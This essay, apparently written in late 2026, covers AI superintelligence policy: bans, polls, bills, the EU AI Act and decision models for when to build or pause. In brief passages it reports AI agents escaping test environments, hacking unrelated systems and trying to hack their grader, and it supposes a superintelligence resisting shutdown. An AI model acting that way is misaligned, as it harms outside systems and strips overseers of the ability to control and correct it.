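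The list of signatories is unusually broad. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures soon after the launch, and by mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute listed about 134,000.

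The institute also polled Americans and found that 64 percent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 percent wanted robust regulation, and 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't show that, because the other 95 percent may want anything from light rules to a ban, or may be unsure.

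Other polls also show public support, but for different measures. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, though many people would support guardrails without wanting a ban. Hashim and colleagues report that voters in a poll for their own publication, Transformer, want the next president to back a slowdown. Transformer's publisher receives money from the Future of Life Institute, as Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* discloses. Support may weaken once voters learn the downsides of a slowdown.

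In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed Pacing the Frontier, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories did not promise to slow their own work. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response to the statement. The bill would have a government centre track how far AI can improve itself, but it would not limit that improvement.

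### American law in December 2026

The first American laws on the most advanced models came from the states. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reviews the first year of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). New York and Illinois have also passed laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Such laws do not limit how capable a system a company can build.

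The federal government has relied on voluntary measures. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of new models by federal agencies. On 29 September, companies and President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own rules, but the accord doesn't limit how capable the company's models may be.

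Congress seemed far from acting in September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus there and a president still opposed to regulation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted superintelligence banned and two other senators had AI safety bills, but no votes were scheduled. By early December there were three more detailed proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones.

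Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least strict and sets no binding federal safety standards. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes the July version, which has since been revised. That version required large developers to undergo yearly audits, register with the government and report serious incidents. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* called it "a visibility bill at heart", though one with an emergency power. The July version applied to developers who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that most of the Claude models of 2026 did not reach.

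Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. The requirement would give companies less reason to build a model they may be unable to sell. But a company could still gain a great deal by using an unreleased model to develop the next one.

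The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, addresses that problem by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally. It is the only one of the three that could directly limit the growth of capability. Under the Act, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require developers to set and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. The Center could also require meaningful human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues interpret this provision as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

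Officials could choose not to use these powers. A limit on how fast capability grows would also only delay that growth. If capability were allowed to double once a year, it could still grow a thousandfold in ten years. Inputs would probably be easier to limit than capability, because officials can count FLOP but have no agreed scale for measuring capability.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that the act would impose civil penalties for violations and let states pass stronger laws. The Commerce Secretary would be able to issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, it will grow about 32-fold in that time. The act is still a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, and sponsors will have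 to reintroduce any unfinished bills when a new Congress convenes in January 2027.

### Europe and international agreements

The European Union has the strongest binding powers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to test general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

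It is unclear how far these powers apply inside a developer's own laboratory. Some lawyers argue that an exemption for research covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Aguirre had already criticised the AI Act for exempting military AI and for failing to treat superintelligence as an unacceptable risk. The Commission may be able to keep a superintelligence off the European market, but a company could still build one outside Europe, for example in California.

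International declarations require less. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks after the signing, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

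| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it would control |
|---|---|---|
| Laws in California, New York and Illinois | Enacted | Disclosure and incident reporting |
| White House accord | Agreed, voluntary | Safety teams and audits |
| EU AI Act | Binding | Testing and access to the EU market |
| Paris Call | Agreed, voluntary | Testing and incident alerts |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Disclosure and audits, with a power to block dangerous models |
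| MONITOR Act | Bill | Release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Release, internal use and possibly the growth of capability |
| Aguirre's caps | Proposal | Capability, through computation |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Proposal | Capability, through computation and research |

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have a binding limit on AI capability in force. This gives determinists only weak evidence that governments can't agree on one, because Aguirre's and MIRI's proposals date from 2025, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after the first nuclear explosion. Governments may have less time with AI, though, because the computation needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year.

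## Decision analysis for those who could build or forbid superhuman AI

Companies and governments have to act before anyone knows how capable AI will become or whether states can jointly limit it. Decision analysis is a method for choosing under such uncertainty. The analyst lists the possible situations, judges how likely each one is and compares what each action would lead to.

| | States can hold back together | States cannot hold back together |
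|---|---|---|
| **Capability stops near the human level** | A company should build and sell AI under ordinary safety rules. A state should regulate harmful uses. Humanity gains little from a general ban. | A company should keep up with its rivals. A state should prepare for job losses and cyberattacks. Humanity should invest in defences. |
| **Capability goes far beyond the human level** | A company should support a limit that also binds its rivals. A state should negotiate one and verify it. Humanity can choose when to build, if ever. | A company should spend any lead on safety work. A state should go as slowly as its lead allows and keep trying for an agreement. Humanity can only make the outcome safer. |

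The interests of companies, states and humanity differ most in the bottom row, where humanity could gain a great deal if every company stopped but each company has little reason to stop alone.

New evidence could move a decision-maker from one cell to another. If several generations of models used far more effective compute but got no better at open-ended research, the top row would become more likely. The recent acceleration in pretraining loss that Cotra and Denain analysed favours the bottom row, but only modestly, because measured capability accelerated much less. A trial in which American and Chinese inspectors reliably found hidden clusters of chips would favour the left column, while a dangerous model that ran on a home computer would favour the right.

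A government can decide whether to prepare a treaty without being sure which cell it is in. Suppose it puts the chance that capability goes far beyond the human level at 50 percent, and the chance that a treaty would work at 20 percent. If the two are independent, preparing a treaty has a 10 percent chance of being useful. The government should still prepare one if success would be worth more than ten times the cost of preparing it.

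### When waiting pays

If states can hold back together, they have to decide for how long. Waiting T years is worthwhile when

fall in the risk of catastrophe × what is at stake > yearly cost of waiting × T

Suppose that a catastrophe would kill everyone alive, about 8.3 billion people, and that a safe superintelligence would prevent all deaths from disease and ageing. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, so roughly 620 million would die during a ten-year wait. The table applies the rule to two sets of invented risks.

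| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe if built now | 5% | 30% |
| Risk if built in ten years | 2% | 10% |
| Expected lives saved by the lower risk | 250 million | 1,660 million |
| Lives lost during the wait | 620 million | 620 million |
| Better choice | Build now | Wait |

Waiting ten years breaks even if the risk falls by about 7.5 percentage points. The starting level matters only because a high risk has further to fall. If ten years of work reduced a 30 percent risk only to 25 percent, waiting would save 415 million lives but lose 620 million.

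Changing the other inputs can also reverse the answer. If superintelligence would prevent only a third of deaths, a ten-year wait would lead to about 207 million deaths that it could have prevented, and waiting would be better even with the low-risk numbers. Anyone who thinks extinction is ten times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive, because it would prevent all future generations from existing, would also favor waiting with those numbers.

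### Bostrom on timing

Bostrom (2026) developed the most detailed version of this calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die without some great advance in medicine. He counts only the interests of people who already exist.

His simplest model compares building superintelligence at once with never building it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would live about 1,400 more years. Building at once then raises life expectancy if the risk x of killing everyone satisfies

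(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33 percent.

When people can also choose to build later, he assumes that safety research cuts the risk by a fixed proportion each year. The best time to wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk today, r is the continuous rate at which it falls, m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to build at once. These are some of the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

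| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best wait is short when safety research is very fast, because most of the work is soon done, and often when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. The best wait also depends heavily on how people value their own future. With a 50 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, the best choice is to build at once. If people discount future years at 3 percent a year, the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best choice is again to build at once.

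Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers have an AGI to study. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and carries a 20 percent risk. Researchers who had the finished system could cut that risk by nearly half in 1.3 years, so his best plan is to reach AGI as soon as possible and then pause for 1.3 years before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The speed-up in safety research is plausible, but nobody has measured it. The plan also requires a developer able to pause for more than a year, and Bostrom notes that the leading developers are only months apart.

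The length of the pause depends on what tests reveal. In Bostrom's model of testing, a system with a 20 percent risk fails a test 20 percent of the time. Suppose a new system is equally likely to have a risk of 5 percent or 80 percent. Its expected risk is 42.5 percent, and passing one test lowers this to 18 percent. If the possible risks were 10 and 20 percent, a pass would lower the expected risk only from 15 to 14.7 percent. Tests like these can identify a very dangerous system, but they are nearly useless for deciding whether a fairly safe one is safe enough.

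### How many people die while the world waits

One assumption in Bostrom's model makes waiting look much more harmful than it is. The model uses a constant annual death rate of 1/40, which gives the right average remaining lifespan but implies that 2.5 percent of people, about 207 million, die each year. That is more than three times the actual number, because most people are young or middle-aged and most of their deaths are decades away.

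With the actual death rate of about 0.75 percent a year and a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the formula gives a wait of about 11 years instead of 8 months. The true figure is somewhat lower, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. Even so, the correction undermines the claim that only brief pauses make sense when the risk is moderate.

Critics have objected more often to Bostrom's decision to leave out future generations. One critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argues that the conclusion depends so heavily on this assumption that readers need to understand it first. Bostrom states it in his subtitle and introduction, and says that other factors would matter to a full judgement. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, interprets the paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position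 abhorrent in present circumstances.

Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) assumes the goal is humanity's survival. The drawback of waiting is then the chance that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity first. If that chance is 0.1 percent a year, and AI risk falls by 10 percent a year, humanity does best to wait until AI risk is below 1 percent. If the chance is 0.5 percent a year, humanity should build AGI when AI risk reaches about 4.5 percent. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

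The table compares these calculations for a risk that starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year.

| What the decision-maker counts | Yearly loss from waiting | Build when the risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now, with Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% of them die | 19% | 8 months |
| People alive now, with the actual death rate | 0.75% of them die | 6% | 11 years |
| The survival of humanity | 0.1% chance of extinction from other causes | 0.9% | 29 years |

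### Build fast, build tools or halt

Barnett and colleagues favour speed because they expect full automation to bring enormous benefits. Larger benefits mean that people lose more with each year of waiting, but also that they would lose more in a catastrophe, which would destroy those benefits for good. Bostrom found that making life after superintelligence 1,000 or 10,000 times better has little more effect on the timing than a modest improvement does. Large benefits are therefore a strong argument for speed only if the risk is already low or waiting would not reduce it much.

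Aguirre would build AI tools that people can control, but not autonomous general systems. If such tools prevented half of the deaths that a superintelligence could prevent, a ten-year wait for superintelligence would need to cut the risk by only 3.7 percentage points to be worthwhile. Bostrom's reasoning supports this, since he writes that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 percent within five years, a 50-year wait might make sense because it would lead to no more deaths than a wait of less than ten years does now. But he doubts that weaker AI would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments have to go through long trials.

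In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide halt because they regard disaster as almost certain. Bostrom notes that they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. If the risk is 99 percent and safety research makes no progress, the best choice in his model is never to build. The best wait is 58 years if the risk falls by 0.1 percent a year, and about 16 years if it falls by 10 percent a year. Even for someone who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's view of the present danger, the best length for a halt depends on how fast safety research can progress.

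### Pacing the frontier

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants to slow AI development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them.

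He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI was like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models are much more informative. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. By the rule above, a two-year delay would mean losing about 124 million lives, so it would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by more than 1.5 percentage points.

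In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei calls a full stop both infeasible and undesirable. One of the laws he proposes would impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much time such measures would buy:

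| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic will try | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and they assume that developers apply the waiting period to every improvement. Anthropic also delayed a pretraining run by six weeks. Lifland estimates that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime.

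Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. The United States' lead over China is much shorter, so he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a joint slowdown. His colleagues Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of a company's computing spent on making AI more capable, which is 64 percent in their example. They estimate that a 15 percent limit from January 2027 would gain about a year, which they would use to set up a more lasting agreement.

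In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticises Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front so that rivals copy its safety practices. He argues that this also encourages those rivals to race to superintelligence, and that the practices are still "woefully inadequate". Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field, but thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy. Anthropic earns its revenue by building these models, so outsiders have reason to check that claim.

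Companies that want to coordinate their pace also need a shared way to measure it. Pachocki (2026) proposes pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Kaplan describes the idea as a series of common limits that each company would promise not to cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. He points out that pretraining loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, so a company could make its models considerably more capable without crossing a limit.

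### What restraint might demand of governments

Bostrom also wrote the best-known argument for very strong controls on technology. His vulnerable world hypothesis, proposed in 2019, is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world is governed very differently. He compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it.

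One of Bostrom's examples is a world in which anybody can make a nuclear bomb from common materials. If one person in a million wanted to use one, there would be about 8,300 such people, and a police force that stopped 99.9 percent of them would still miss about eight. Every country's government would have to detect nearly every attempt before it succeeded. Bostrom imagined a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. He presented this as something his vulnerable world hypothesis might require, and also discussed its dangers.

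How far this applies to AI depends on what it takes to build a superintelligence. As long as it takes a huge data centre, governments can watch a few companies and leave everybody else alone. If better algorithms make it possible on a home computer, a ban would require something much closer to the panopticon. Bostrom's paper on timing warns that a pause might last until the technology was ungovernable, and that enforcing it might move the world towards totalitarianism.

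Critics worry most that the remedy could itself lead to tyranny. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that a world government would make lasting totalitarianism more likely, because no freer country would be left to compete with it or show its subjects a better life. A permanent tyranny could be about as bad as the disaster the remedy was meant to prevent, so the calculation should include its probability too.

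The urn model also leaves out the effects that inventions have on one another. Vaccines make some germs less dangerous, and better software can defend against hackers. A technology that would be a black ball today might be harmless once the right defences exist. This favours developing defences first, but that helps little if an attack is much easier than any defence. The hypothesis is also hard to test, because survivors can observe only worlds that have not drawn a black ball.

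### Who may decide

Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable. By his formula, if the risk falls by 10 percent a year, an 80-year-old with a 5 percent chance of dying each year should want it built once the risk drops to about 32 percent. A healthy 30-year-old, whose chance of dying within a year is around 0.1 percent, should want to wait until the risk is far lower. Neither has an obvious right to choose for the other, and a company has even less of one, since it would keep the profits and impose the danger on everyone.

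Binder argues that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a bigger risk than would be best for humanity. A new safety technique might lower the risk to a level they will accept, and they might then build a system they would otherwise have left alone. Spreading the technique could therefore increase the danger.

Even if everybody agreed to build a superintelligence, they would still have to decide how much to let it govern. This became a public dispute on 25 November 2026, when *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported in Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover"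 of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI against a loss of "agency and control".

Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) quotes him as saying AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and reports his view that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up self-determination. The three companies are competitors, so some of the argument may be about reputation.

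Amodei distinguishes AI that governs people from AI that carries out tasks for them. Castro observes that the industry finds it increasingly hard to separate the two. A minister who approves 500 AI-written decisions a day without reading them still has the legal power to decide but no longer uses it. Software development is already moving in this direction, since Claude wrote more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code in September.

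When people decide whether to give an AI system power, it matters a great deal whether they could take it back. A city that lets an AI system run its traffic lights can switch it off if the results are bad. A superintelligence that controlled an army might be able to stop people from switching it off, so they would have to make the right decision the first time. The case for waiting is strongest for decisions that might be irreversible, because people who wait can still hand over power later.

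### Facts and values

Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about facts. Both want the risk to be very small, but Amodei thinks a year or two could help greatly, while Lifland thinks success will take many years. Records of how quickly researchers find and fix dangerous behaviour in successive models could help settle this. The questions of how much medicine can gain from narrow AI and whether inspectors can find hidden chips are also factual.

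The 11-year and 29-year waits assume the same AI risk and the same rate of safety progress. They differ because of a value judgment about how much future generations should count, which no experiment can settle. The dispute about handing over power is also partly about values. One person may want people to govern themselves even if a superintelligence would govern better, while another may care only about the results.

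People can act before they settle every disagreement. If ten years of work would reduce the risk from 30 percent to 10 percent, someone who counts only the people now alive should wait, and so should someone who cares most about the survival of humanity. Both could sign a ten-year agreement and argue about what to do next while it was in force.
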